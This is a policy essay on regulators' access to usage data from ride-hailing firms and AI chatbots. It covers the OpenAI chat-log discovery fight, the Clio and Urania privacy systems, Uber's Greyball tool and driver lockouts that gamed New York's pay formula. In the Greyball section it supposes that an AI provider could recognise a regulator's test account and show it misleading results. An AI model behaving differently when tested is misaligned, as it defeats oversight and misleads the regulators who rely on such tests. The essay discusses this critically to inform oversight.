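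Wang stood by the order in December. She reasoned that conversations that reproduced no article were still relevant because they bore on OpenAI's defence of "fair use", the US rule that allows some copying without permission. She found that users had enough protection because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI kept, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited who could read it. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps, and that Wang didn't have to choose the least intrusive option.

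In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court has since given less weight to that kind of choice, though that case concerned the police. Wang relied on the protective order as well as de-identification, and she never found that de-identified logs were safe for anyone to read. A regulator publishing the same logs would have no such order.

The parties then disputed the de-identification itself. OpenAI supplied the sample in December 2025, but allegedly with so many redactions that the court called it unusable, as Сизов reports. If so, removing enough text to protect the users also removed what the publishers needed. The publishers suspect a different motive. In July 2026 they asked the judge to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, and their filing said the company "chose obstruction", according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

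The plaintiffs' most telling allegation is that, before the lawsuit, OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations and used it to study copying. They also accuse the company of deleting billions of ChatGPT responses after they sued, and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* also describes the concealment accusation. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

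If the database existed, OpenAI's complaint about the burden was much weaker than it sounded. A regulator that hears the same complaint should first ask what anonymised collections the company already keeps. In early November 2026, the publishers in the case were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle questions such as fair use without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

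### Grouping conversations without reading them

Users may object to human readers even inside the company. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations without consent. A model could instead read the conversations and show people only a summary of what many users do.

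Anthropic built such a system, called Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in a 2024 paper of the same name. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
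3. A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each group and writes a title and summary for the group.
4. The system arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

Clio has a minimum group size, as Chicago does, and discards groups that represent too few users or conversations. Another model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that seem to identify someone. An analyst might see a group called "help with tax forms" but not the forms themselves.

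Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a good result, but real conversations are probably messier, and users who want to hide a purpose will describe it misleadingly. To test privacy, the researchers had a model look for personal details after each stage of Clio's processing. It found fewer after each stage, and very few in the finished groups.

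The privacy test can fail because a model may miss the same identifying clue when it checks a summary as when it wrote it. Clio also gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy, so if a group's summary includes an unusual detail from one conversation, protection depends on a model detecting it.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues at Google presented Urania, a system meant to close that gap. It adds noise when it forms the groups and again when it counts the keywords in each one. A model then writes the summary from the noisy keywords, not the conversations, so the guarantee of differential privacy also covers the summary. In the team's tests, an attack designed to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data worked less well against Urania than against a system modelled on Clio. Urania's summaries lose detail, however, because a list of common keywords contains less information about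 a group than the conversations do.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each conversation counts as one record, a man who discusses his illness with a chatbot 50 times gets much weaker protection than someone who mentions an illness once.

An agency could use either system to learn how many people ask chatbots for medical advice, without anyone reading their prompts. Neither would be much help in finding one person planning an attack, because a group of one is too small for Clio to show and Urania adds noise specifically to hide any single person's record.

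## Who else sees the data once the regulator has it?

California's ride-hailing companies began sending yearly reports to the CPUC in 2014, but for years the cities where they operated couldn't read them. In footnote 42 of its 2013 decision, the commission had told companies to file the reports confidentially, because it accepted that publication might put these new firms at an unfair disadvantage. It left room to require public reports later.

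The CPUC made some exceptions to this secrecy. According to its *Response to Assemblymember Gonzalez* (2020), the commission posted figures on service for disabled passengers going back to 2014. In 2019 it also agreed to share company records with the state's air pollution agency.

San Francisco had no such agreement. SFBay's *Uber, Lyft combine for 170,000 weekday trips* reported that the commission refused to share the companies' data despite requests from city officials. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) had to estimate the traffic from other sources. The city later told the commission that finding substitute data had taken hundreds of hours of staff time and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

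### San Francisco asks Uber instead

San Francisco's city attorney tried another route and subpoenaed Uber for the reports it had filed with the commission from 2013 to 2017 and the raw data behind them. The city suspected unsafe driving, illegal parking, poor service for disabled riders and underpayment of drivers. News reports had said that Uber's incentives led some people to drive as far as 200 miles to the city and then work another 12 to 16 hours.

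In *City and County of San Francisco v. Uber*, an appeals court in 2019 ordered Uber to give the city copies of reports that a state agency already held. The court asked only whether the reports were reasonably relevant, because a city attorney may investigate any business in the city that may be breaking the law. Drivers' hours and miles were relevant to road safety, and the figures on accessible vehicles to disability law.

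The subpoena was a poor substitute for routine access because it covered past years and suspected violations. A planner deciding where to put a loading bay needs current data and isn't investigating anyone.

### The commission changes its mind

In March 2020 the commission ended the presumption of secrecy for future reports. The CPUC reasoned in its *Decision on Data Confidentiality Issues Track 3* (2020) that competitors could no longer rival Uber and Lyft, so publication was unlikely to put the two companies at an unfair disadvantage. A company that wanted to keep information secret now had to file a motion 90 days before its report was due, with a sworn statement of the facts justifying secrecy.

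Uber and Lyft asked to keep large parts of their 2020 reports secret. In December 2020 an administrative law judge let them withhold exact coordinates, drivers' personal details and some information about accidents and assaults, but rejected most of their other claims. Lyft appealed and lost in May 2022. The California Public Utilities Commission paused its order that June while Lyft asked it to reconsider, but ruled against Lyft again in February 2023. Meanwhile, the companies filed new motions every year, mostly repeating their old arguments.

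These disputes kept data from the public even when the companies were losing, so a weak claim could keep data secret for years. As late as March 2024, the CPUC's *TNC Data Portal* offered 2021 reports that left out information the companies claimed was a trade secret.

SFCTA asked for the 2020 reports in February 2022. The commission handled this as a public-records request, so SFCTA, a government agency, got the same version as any member of the public. The agency wrote in *Introduction and purpose* that only Uber's reports met the commission's requirements and that Lyft's were substantially incomplete. It had hoped to use such reports to check the revenue from a ride tax that voters approved in 2019. When the agency published its analysis, *TNCs 2020* (2023), the newest trips in it were almost three years old.

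### Is a trip record a trade secret?

Under California law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Each passenger can tell anyone about their own ride, but Lyft claimed that only it had the full set of ride data, from which a rival could learn where and when people wanted rides and how many drivers were available.

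The commission at first rejected almost all of this. In its decision on Lyft's appeal, the CPUC found that the data was not a unique compilation and had no independent value, and that Lyft had not adequately protected it. In December 2023 it ordered companies to publish their reports for 2014 to 2019, with times rounded to the nearest half hour. The CPUC's *Decision Requiring Transportation Network Companies to Submit Their Annual Reports* (2023) noted that commission staff had designed the templates and told companies how to fill them in, which made it hard to call the resulting spreadsheet Lyft's own creation.

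Lyft then strengthened its evidence by describing its secure network and its employees' confidentiality agreements, and by naming firms that trade in mobility data. At least one outsider had asked about buying or licensing its trip data. San Francisco's best argument for access had been its complaint about wasted staff time. Lyft cited that complaint as proof that the data was worth money and should therefore stay secret.

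In October 2024 the commission accepted that the older data once had economic value and agreed to consider whether it still did. The CPUC's proposed *Decision Following Limited Rehearing of Decision 23-12-015* (2025) concluded that it did, because Lyft still used the old records to study supply and demand, and a new company might learn from them how Lyft had grown with limited resources. That is plausible, but data can be valuable to a broker even if releasing it would do Lyft little harm.

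In August 2025, the commission reached a similar conclusion about the 2021 to 2024 reports. The CPUC's *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* (2025) accepted that the trip data was a trade secret but ordered its release because the commission judged the public interest to be stronger. Local governments could use the data to study congestion and pollution, and the public could see whether companies served every neighbourhood and treated disabled passengers fairly. The commission dismissed many of the companies' predictions of harm as speculation.

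Lyft objected that the commission had used the wrong legal test, and in July 2026 the commission agreed. It had combined two exemptions in California's public-records law. One is specific to privileged information such as trade secrets. The other is a general exemption that weighs the public interest for and against disclosure, and it applies only when no specific exemption does.

The CPUC's *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision 25-08-035* (2026) explains that an agency may override a trade-secret claim only if secrecy would "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The party seeking disclosure must show that the particular information is necessary, not just useful. In 2025, Lyft raised much the same objection over the older reports, and the proposed decision dismissed it as moot.

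San Francisco will find this test harder to pass. A general wish to study congestion may not be enough, but the city might pass if it needs certain records to prove that drivers avoid a particular district. Under the test, companies can also propose something less drastic than publication, possibly giving the city the data in confidence.

### Twelve years from trip to disclosure

The 2025 decision told companies to submit public versions of their reports at two-week intervals, starting with the newest. Two months later, the CPUC's *Order Granting a Partial Stay of Decision 25-08-035* (2025) paused this requirement for reports from 2021 onwards. The older reports were still due, and the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Clarifying Transportation Network Companies' Compliance Duties* (2026) set a single deadline of 31 March 2026 for them after Uber documented how much work they would take.

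According to the CPUC's *Required Reports for Transportation Network Companies*, each of these reports covered trips from 1 September to 31 August. The delays below follow from those dates.

| Report | Trips covered | Public version | Time from trip to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | September 2013 to August 2014 | Due 31 March 2026 | 11 years 7 months to 12 years 7 months |
| 2019 | September 2018 to August 2019 | Due 31 March 2026 | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 7 months |
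| 2020, Uber's first public version | September 2019 to August 2020 | Sent to SFCTA in February 2022 | About 1½ to 2½ years |
| 2020, all companies | September 2019 to August 2020 | Due 31 March 2026 | 5 years 7 months to 6 years 7 months |
| 2021, with the disputed data | September 2020 to August 2021 | Still in dispute in July 2026 | At least 4 years 10 months to 5 years 10 months |

The figures for March 2026 assume that the companies met the deadline. Lyft had also asked the commission to wait at least two years before publishing each future report. The commission refused because Lyft had given no factual or legal basis for the delay. Yet most of the earlier reports had gone unpublished for much longer than two years.

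### New York and Seattle

New York published its data far sooner. Its taxi commission initially released trip records on request, and by 2016 it was posting for-hire trip records online, even though an earlier release had exposed taxi drivers' identities.

The commercial damage that companies warned about is harder to find. Uber called its New York records trade secrets in 2014, but it and Lyft are now the only companies with the city's high-volume licence. Publication may have hurt them in ways outsiders can't see, and the public files are less detailed than the companies' own. Still, the California companies should have had to explain why publication would hurt them more there than in New York.

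Seattle's dispute concerned less detailed data, the reports on rides by ZIP code that ride-hailing companies gave the city. When someone requested the reports under Washington's public-records law, Lyft and an Uber subsidiary sued to stop their release. In *Lyft v. City of Seattle* (2018), the state's Supreme Court called the trade-secret question "a close call" but agreed with the companies that the reports were trade secrets. It still sent the case back because the lower court had used the wrong test when it blocked the release. California's commission was in a similar position eight years later.

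The Seattle case matters for AI because even totals can be trade secrets. An AI provider could claim that its monthly count of coding or medical requests is a trade secret too.

### What would publication reveal about passengers?

The California commission said that rounding times to the half hour was twice as protective as Chicago's rounding to 15 minutes, and that it knew of no privacy complaints in Chicago. But it declined to adopt Chicago's minimum group size.

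The commission also published data for smaller areas than Chicago, which publishes nothing smaller than a census tract. At SFCTA's request, the final 2025 decision required companies to disclose the census block where each trip began and ended. Yet the commission defended its approach by saying that nobody could tell from a ZIP code whether a passenger had visited a sensitive place. That argument has little bearing on census blocks, which can be as small as a single city block.

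Lyft had hired two academics, Jan Whittington and Feiyang Sun, to test the risk. In two years of older data, they found that 64% of trips had a unique combination of pick-up ZIP code, drop-off ZIP code and 15-minute period. The commission answered that a unique trip doesn't reveal who took it, but someone who saw the passenger leave could work out which trip was theirs.

Small companies have more reason to worry because their passengers are easier to identify among fewer trips. Nomad, which runs services for transit agencies and employers, found that on a typical day in spring 2022, 41% of its trips were the only ones to start in their census tract. HopSkipDrive mainly drives children, including foster children. The commission gave it no special treatment, reasoning that the reports don't name passengers. But someone who knows which block a child lives on could use a trip record to find the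 child's school.

The July 2026 order also reopened the privacy question. The commission had reasoned that because it rounded the data, passengers had no protected privacy interest. It must now decide whether they have such an interest before asking whether rounding protects it well enough.

### Can the police have it?

When an agency keeps a copy of trip data, police have a second place to ask for it. A company may resist to keep its customers' trust, but an agency has less reason to refuse another part of government. Los Angeles's data rules for scooters let police get raw trip records only through legal process, such as a court order or subpoena. That is better than informal sharing, though a rider may never hear about the request.

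The Fourth Amendment may not protect riders much once the agency has the data. The CPUC's view is that other laws govern whether an agency may publish company records it already holds. If courts apply the same reasoning to sharing with police, riders will depend on statutes and the agency's own rules for protection. Once an agency publishes data, detectives can download it like anyone else.

Some sharing with law enforcement is much easier to defend. The judge who ruled on the 2020 reports counted it as a benefit that prosecutors might use trip data to sue companies that neglected certain neighbourhoods. That use is close to the commission's reason for collecting the data, unlike tracing a passenger. A sharing rule should treat the two kinds of request differently, even if they come from the same prosecutor's office.

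California's first reports were still the subject of orders 11 years after they were due. Deleting them after a year or two would have protected passengers, but nobody could have used them to study the industry's early growth. A compromise would be to keep summary tables and delete the individual trip records once staff have finished with them, unless someone has already requested them.

### Could someone else hold the records?

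A university or other outside body can hold raw data and release only results. Whittington and Sun did something similar for Lyft, which gave them confidential access to its reports from 2014 to 2022. They produced percentages for the commission without publishing individual trips. But Lyft had chosen them, and it used their findings to support its motion. An independent custodian would have to take questions from the city as well.

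The University of Washington, where Whittington works, has run a repository of this kind for transport data. Companies and agencies can share records through it under agreements that limit how the records are used, and researchers can start with artificial data that has similar patterns. A repository like this needs money and skilled staff. A state university may itself have to answer public-records requests, so giving it the data doesn't guarantee secrecy.

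### Deciding before the first file arrives

For most of this dispute, San Francisco could either go without the data or ask the commission to release it to everyone. Its planners mainly needed confidential access. The commission could have allowed this in 2013 by specifying which agencies would receive the reports, what they could use them for, and when a less detailed version would become public.

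Changing the rule later gave the companies another objection. HopSkipDrive argued that companies had relied on the promise of secrecy and might have acted differently without it. Lyft claimed that publication would take its property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. The commission replied that Lyft couldn't reasonably have expected permanent secrecy, and it had in fact warned in footnote 42 that the rule might change. But a clear rule at the start would have prevented much of this dispute.

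The best argument for publication is that it lets outsiders check the regulator as well as the companies. In 2016 the commission ordered ride-hailing companies to submit plans for studying their effects on congestion, road safety and the environment. SFCTA found no sign in the record that any company had submitted one. A city with confidential access might have noticed that the plans were missing but been unable to tell anyone.

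Secrecy is easier to justify for detailed records, especially those of small companies with vulnerable passengers. A regulator can sensibly publish rough figures soon and share individual trip records only with agencies that have stated a need for them. The commission did neither for San Francisco in the years when the city most wanted the data.

An agency could publish totals from AI usage data but should keep prompts from almost everyone, including most of its own staff. Public-records laws generally favour disclosure, so a law that lets an agency collect prompts should also exempt them from records requests and state when police may see them. The law should also settle trade-secret claims over totals in advance. Lyft's claim over its 2014 data was still unresolved in 2025, and few AI models stay in use nearly that long.

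## Was the data accurate, and did it change decisions?

New York began using its ride-hailing data much sooner than California did. Since February 2019, the city's taxi commission has used figures from Uber and Lyft to set the minimum the companies must pay drivers per trip. A small change in those figures can be worth a lot of money, and in 2024 the companies changed them by controlling which drivers could log in.

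### How the city pays drivers for waiting

Drivers spend much of a shift without a passenger, either waiting for a request or driving to a pick-up. The commission wanted pay to cover that time too, so it built the formula around the utilization rate, the share of drivers' logged-in time spent carrying passengers:

$$\text{utilization rate} = \frac{\text{time with passengers}}{\text{time waiting} + \text{time driving to pick-ups} + \text{time with passengers}}$$

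The utilization rate combines all drivers at both companies. To find the minimum pay for a trip, a company divides the trip's basic pay by this rate. In an example from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, drivers log in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million of them, so utilization is 50%. The company must then pay at least $40 for a trip with basic pay of $20, and the extra $20 covers an equal period of waiting.

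Until 2025, if utilization for a calendar year was at least 53%, companies could calculate the next year's pay as if it had been 58%. If it was lower, they had to use the actual figure starting the following March.

| Measured utilization | Rate applied | Pay for the $20 trip |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $40.00 |
| 52.9% | 52.9% | $37.81 |
| 53% | 58% | $34.48 |
| 58% | 58% | $34.48 |

Companies in the commission's example could move from the first row to the third without carrying more passengers, just by removing about 113,000 of the million idle hours from the count. Each $20 trip would then cost them $5.52 less.

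The commission's chair told the city council that the gap between 53% and 58% was meant to keep small dips in utilization from tempting companies to shut drivers out (Do, 2025, *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do*). But it also made the last fraction of a percentage point below 53% extremely valuable to companies. The gap lowered drivers' pay too, since at a true rate of 53% they received only about 91% of what the formula would otherwise have given them.

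The 58% figure was uncertain from the start because it came from limited samples that companies supplied before the city's fuller reporting rules began in 2019. Two of those companies, Juno and Via, have since left the New York market.

### How Uber and Lyft locked drivers out

The economists who studied the pay formula for the city in 2018 expected companies to raise utilization by taking on fewer new drivers. According to the commission, the companies kept adding drivers for years and then restricted existing drivers through lockouts, in which the app blocks a driver from logging in or logs the driver off partway through a shift. The driver may wait in the car until the app allows access again, but those hours are not counted in the utilization rate.

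Lyft and Uber both did this in 2019. The Rideshare Guy, a blog for drivers, reported that Lyft began requiring drivers to complete 160 rides in 30 days, up from 100, to escape its restrictions, and that Uber followed with harsher limits that shut some drivers out for hours.

Lockouts returned in May 2024, when utilization was falling below 53% and the companies faced higher pay rates the next year. Uber started them and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. At first, the companies suggested they locked drivers out when few passengers wanted rides.

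Drivers' accounts undermined that explanation. Bloomberg reporters used a tool they built on WhatsApp to collect reports from more than 800 drivers, and interviewed 118 of them. Bloomberg's *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts* says lockouts happened at nearly every hour of the week, including hours when Uber had told drivers they could work. Hundreds took place near surge zones, where more passengers want rides than drivers can serve. The reporters applied the city's pay formula to six months of rides and estimated that the companies had withheld millions of dollars.

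Uber told City Limits that it met the 53% requirement on its own but Lyft didn't, so the industry-wide average forced Uber to make up the difference. The arithmetic is right. If Lyft had 30% of logged-in hours and a 50% rate, Uber would need 54.3% to bring the average up to 53%. Lyft accused Uber of trying to change the rules to Lyft's disadvantage, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Responds to NYC Minimum Pay Rule With Driver Lockouts*.

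The rule gave the companies a strong incentive to lock drivers out, and Uber said it had stopped taking on new drivers in January 2024. The drivers' union, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, also blamed the commission for issuing thousands of new vehicle licences while utilization was falling. But instead of locking drivers out, the companies could have accepted a utilization rate below 53% and paid more per trip, as the rule required when drivers had less work.

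In July 2024 the city announced a deal. According to City Limits, Uber would begin phasing out lockouts and aim to end them by early September if Lyft kept its own utilization above an agreed level. On 4 September, Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024) reported that the lockouts were continuing.

### Was the data false?

A driver who has passengers for four hours of an eight-hour shift has a utilization rate of 50%. If Uber locks her out of the app for one of the idle hours, it reports four hours out of seven, and her rate rises to 57%. Every entry in the file can still be correct, because she was logged out for that hour, and an auditor who compared the file with Uber's servers would find no errors.

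On this view, the data was true but described behaviour that the companies had changed to suit the measure. The union disagreed and called the data "corrupted". In the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Public Hearing Comments* (2025), the union pointed out that the rule counts all the time when drivers "have made themselves available" for work. A driver locked out mid-shift has made herself available, so the company should have reported that time. This argument is strong for drivers who were already working, but weaker for those who saw that the app was closed and stayed at home, because nobody knows whether they would have worked.

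Inaccurate records and changed behaviour need different remedies. Audits and fines can deter a company from inventing trips or leaving out hours that the rule clearly covers. If the records are accurate but the behaviour has changed, the regulator has to change the measure or what depends on it.

Uber had earlier deceived officials much more directly. In March 2017 The New York Times reported that Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify suspected city inspectors, partly from their credit card details and how often they opened the app near government offices. In Portland, Oregon, where Uber had launched without permission in 2014, the app showed these users cars that didn't exist. Days after the report, Uber said it would stop using the tool against local regulators. A test ride is useless if the company recognises the tester, and an AI provider that recognised a regulator's test account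 could similarly show it misleading results.

### What New York changed in 2025

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission adopted a new rule on 25 June 2025, effective 1 August, according to its *Van Hailin'*. The rule fixes the utilization rate used for the per-minute part of drivers' pay at 53.3%, the actual rate from May 2023 to April 2024. The commission chose that period because it was the most recent 12 months without lockouts.

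Uber objected that the commission had picked the period afterwards and without warning. The complaint deserves an answer, because a regulator with that freedom could pick whichever year suits it. The union replied that the period covered all four seasons and that nobody could repair the later data. That seems right, since the companies had kept no count of the hours drivers would have worked.

For the per-mile part, the commission introduced a separate rate of 68.5%, the share of drivers' miles driven with a passenger. It is higher than the time rate because drivers cover little distance while they wait. This more accurate measure cut the minimum pay per mile from about $1.36 in 2024 to $1.24, even though the commission had raised its estimate of drivers' cost per mile. Higher pay per minute more than offset the cut, so the minimum for a typical trip of 30 minutes and 7.5 miles rose by about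 5% to $29.07. The inflation adjustment in New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026) brings it to about $30.05.

The commission no longer recalculates the utilization rates used for pay each year. It publishes the measured rates but must make a new rule to change the ones used for pay, so a lockout no longer automatically lowers the next year's pay. Uber's spokesman, Josh Gold, welcomed the change and said the old link had "created perverse incentives". The union also liked it but worried about keeping the rate fixed if drivers get less work. If true utilization fell to 48%, drivers would get only 90% of the pay that the formula intends for their time.

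The rule also limits lockouts directly. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must keep the app open to them for 16 hours, and the 16 hours start again after an eight-hour break. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

The new requirement to record why a driver is unavailable supplies the information whose absence hid the missing hours. A lockout like those of 2024 should now appear as "supply management". But the company chooses the label, so it could record a lockout as a penalty for declining too many requests, a penalty the rule allows without notice. The commission would need to compare the labels with drivers' complaints to catch that.

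### What has happened since

Uber said in June 2025 that it expected no more lockouts. *NYC TLC Market Update* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) reported that by that September, year-to-date utilization was 55.5% at Uber, 53.2% at Lyft and 54.8% overall. Most of those months came before the new rule, and the rise has more than one possible cause. For example, Uber was keeping new drivers on a waiting list, which would raise utilization without locking anyone out.

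The commission's board must vote to change the fixed rates, and it had empty seats in November 2026. That month the mayor nominated three members, and the union's director, Bhairavi Desai, said the commission couldn't regulate the companies properly without a full board, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers* (2026).

A separate dispute concerns a 2026 city law that would stop Uber and Lyft from removing drivers from their platforms without formal notice or an investigation. BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026) reports that both companies sued, saying the law would make them keep dangerous drivers. A federal judge has temporarily blocked it, and Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions have asked an appeals court to lift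 the block. The city had already proposed record-keeping and reporting rules to enforce the law, so the case may also determine how much officials learn about why drivers lose their work.

### What the trip records couldn't show

To set pay per mile, the commission needed to know what drivers spend on their cars, which isn't in trip records or vehicle positions. It hired the economist James Parrott, who surveyed more than 89,000 drivers. Only 6,757 replied, and the response rate was 4.8% after he removed outliers.

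Uber criticized the survey as unrepresentative because people who drove more than 40 hours a week made up twice as large a share of respondents as of all drivers in the companies' records. Parrott replied that full-time drivers do most of the work, since those driving at least 30 hours a week provided three-quarters of trips in 2023. Both sides used the mandated data to argue about the survey, which is a good use of the data even though it couldn't answer the original question.

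Uber's consultants put fuel at 13.6 cents a mile, close to Parrott's 13.8, but they put the cost of buying the car at 13.8 cents, about half Parrott's 28. Much of the dispute was over what a car is worth after five years of city driving. Parrott had assumed it was worth almost nothing, while the companies said it still had resale value. The commission checked trade-in prices, found averages of $7,200 for petrol cars and $10,800 for electric ones, and cut its estimate of drivers' costs from 87.1 to 85 cents a mile.

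The companies were therefore useful critics of the regulator's figures, even though they had manipulated their own. They had to work quickly, though. Uber said the commission released over 600 pages of survey material only hours before comments were due, and the commission then extended the deadline by a month.

### Who checks the files?

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission received unusually detailed data but did not prevent lockouts. In his September 2024 *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates*, city comptroller Brad Lander asked what the commission did to make sure that reported utilization was accurate and matched drivers' experience. He also requested the raw trip data and any correspondence about the July deal.

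Schneider quotes a notice about the public files, apparently from the commission, which says that it publishes what bases submit and "cannot guarantee or confirm the accuracy of the data". The commission considers location data from Uber and Lyft more reliable than data from smaller bases. California's files had simpler faults, such as the two missing weeks in Uber's 2020 data.

Scooter data is easier to check because inspectors can go and look at the scooters. Street tests like those in Los Angeles can reveal errors that checking the file alone would miss. But to judge the data, a city needs to know how often companies fail these tests, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If inspectors test 100 randomly chosen scooters and find five errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

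How much an error matters depends on how the city uses the data. Suppose a company takes 1,000 scooters off the street one night and 2% of its removal messages go missing. The city will still count 20 scooters as on the street when they are in a warehouse. A planner choosing a route for a bike lane can ignore that error, but a company at its fleet limit could face a penalty because of it.

Parking is harder still, because GPS readings are often wrong by several metres, enough to show a scooter in the road when it is blocking a doorway. Inspectors can use the data to find the right part of the street, but a fine should depend on a photograph or a visit.

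### The staff and vendors a city needs

Chitturi and Puentes (2023), in *Data for Environmentally Sustainable and Inclusive Urban Mobility*, found that American cities had been slow to build mobility data into their planning because they lacked people, technology and money. Public agencies often had too few data scientists to analyse the data and too few senior managers able to negotiate contracts for it. The paper recommended that large cities build their own teams and small ones hire a third party. Firms such as Populus sell software that turns scooter feeds into maps and counts, but hiring one means that another company holds riders' trip data.

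New York is much better equipped than most cities, but its commission is still small for its job. Hines (2026), in *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines*, told the council that about 500 staff oversee nearly 300,000 licence holders, who completed more than 320 million trips in 2025. The proposed budget of $57.9 million is about 18 cents a trip, and it also has to pay for vehicle inspections and street patrols. About 13% of posts were vacant, down from 30% a year earlier.

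A city can also buy data instead of requiring it. Boston's transit authority used phone location data from a private company, StreetLight Data, to decide where to expand service. Buying data avoids a legal fight with ride-hailing companies, but phone location data wouldn't show what a particular driver earned.

### Decisions that relied on the data

The clearest recent example is New York's decision on how many for-hire cars to allow. In its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026), the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission used trip counts, earnings and waiting times to decide against new licences, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. Uber and Lyft trips had risen 4.9% in a year. The average wait had grown from 4.8 to 5.4 minutes, which was still within the range seen since 2018. The data informed the decision but didn't settle it, because someone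 who wanted more cars could have cited the same increase in waiting.

According to the review, Uber and Lyft trips that began in Manhattan fell by about 478,000, or 6.1%, between January 2025 and January 2026. Many of those trips had probably moved to yellow cabs. The commission learned this from a different set of companies, the taxi-booking apps, which it had required since mid-2025 to report where each request came from. The new field showed that Uber had forwarded more than 800,000 Manhattan requests to taxis in a single month. Without it, the commission could easily have attributed the drop to the new congestion toll, which charges a ride-hailing trip $1.50 and a taxi trip 75 cents.

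According to Chitturi and Puentes, Chicago used its ride-hailing records to study the effects of the trips, then restructured its tax on them to reduce congestion and encourage public transport use. The records suited this task because the city needed to know where and when trips took place, but not who took them.

Outsiders have also used the published data. *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City*, by Konishi, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, compared drivers' pay and passengers' fares with the city's minimum rates. Slee, who runs a public dashboard, calculates utilization for Toronto from the hours the city publishes. This kind of work lets people outside government check an agency's calculations, though neither the fares nor the logged-in hours would reveal a lockout on their own.

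The evidence for parking enforcement is weaker. Los Angeles used parking enforcement to justify collecting live data, but its explanation didn't satisfy the hearing officer in Jump's case.

### Data that agencies collected but didn't use

Agencies announce the decisions they base on data, but they have little reason to report data they never used. Because unused data is harder to document, a list of successes will make any mandate look better than it was.

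New York's pay rule provides one well-documented case of data going unused. By 2025 the commission had received more than five years of detailed vehicle positions from Uber and Lyft that it could have used to calculate how far drivers travelled without passengers. Throughout those years it applied only the time-based rate. When it finally calculated the distance rate, the result was different enough to change the per-mile minimum by a large amount. AutoMarketplace noted in September 2025 that the commission still had not released an updated figure.

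Some data goes unused because one agency holds it and another has the power to act on it. Chitturi and Puentes found that about two-thirds of American states have barred local governments from regulating ride-hailing companies, which limits what a city can do with any trip data it obtains. San Francisco had the opposite problem, and for years managed its streets without access to the state's data.

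A city may have good reason to keep scooter routes in case of a crash, even though it will never need most of them. But the privacy risk to riders starts when the agency receives the file, whether or not anyone opens it. If the city needs routes only after a crash, the company could keep them for a fixed period and hand over a single trip when an investigator asks. That wouldn't have worked for driver pay in New York, because the formula depends on every driver's hours.

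## What can overseers see of AI use today?

No American or European law in force in December 2026 requires AI companies to send regulators regular records of how people use their models. Outsiders learn about that use mainly from statistics the companies choose to publish. Regulators also receive safety documents and reports of serious incidents.

### Statistics that companies choose to publish

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with its model Claude, is the closest thing to a public trip file for AI. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from its consumer website and the API that developers use to build Claude into their products. Each edition up to then had drawn on only seven days of data.

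By June, Anthropic (2026) was sampling conversations every day, which let it track usage by the hour. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before US tax returns were due, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

The public waited about ten weeks to read about the tax rush. In mid-November, Anthropic's index page still gave 26 June as the date of its latest update. Hourly sampling did not speed up publication, just as collecting vehicle positions every 60 seconds did not speed up the release of the New York taxi commission's files.

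Anthropic designed the index to study work. It sorts conversations by task and output, and shows that 17% of ordinary Claude conversations mainly produce an explanation and 15% a document or report. An official worried about hacking would learn very little from it. The June edition also links usage to a survey of about 9,700 users, but Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions, and only 12% of the sample were women. A separate study in November, on how scientists use Claude, covered 207,049 sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

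OpenAI publishes faster. It updated its *Signals individual data* (2026), which draws on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, on 26 October, when the September messages were 26 to 55 days old. The public therefore got these figures almost as quickly as Chicago gets its ride-hailing files. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) released the data in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* under an open licence, so anyone may download and reuse it.

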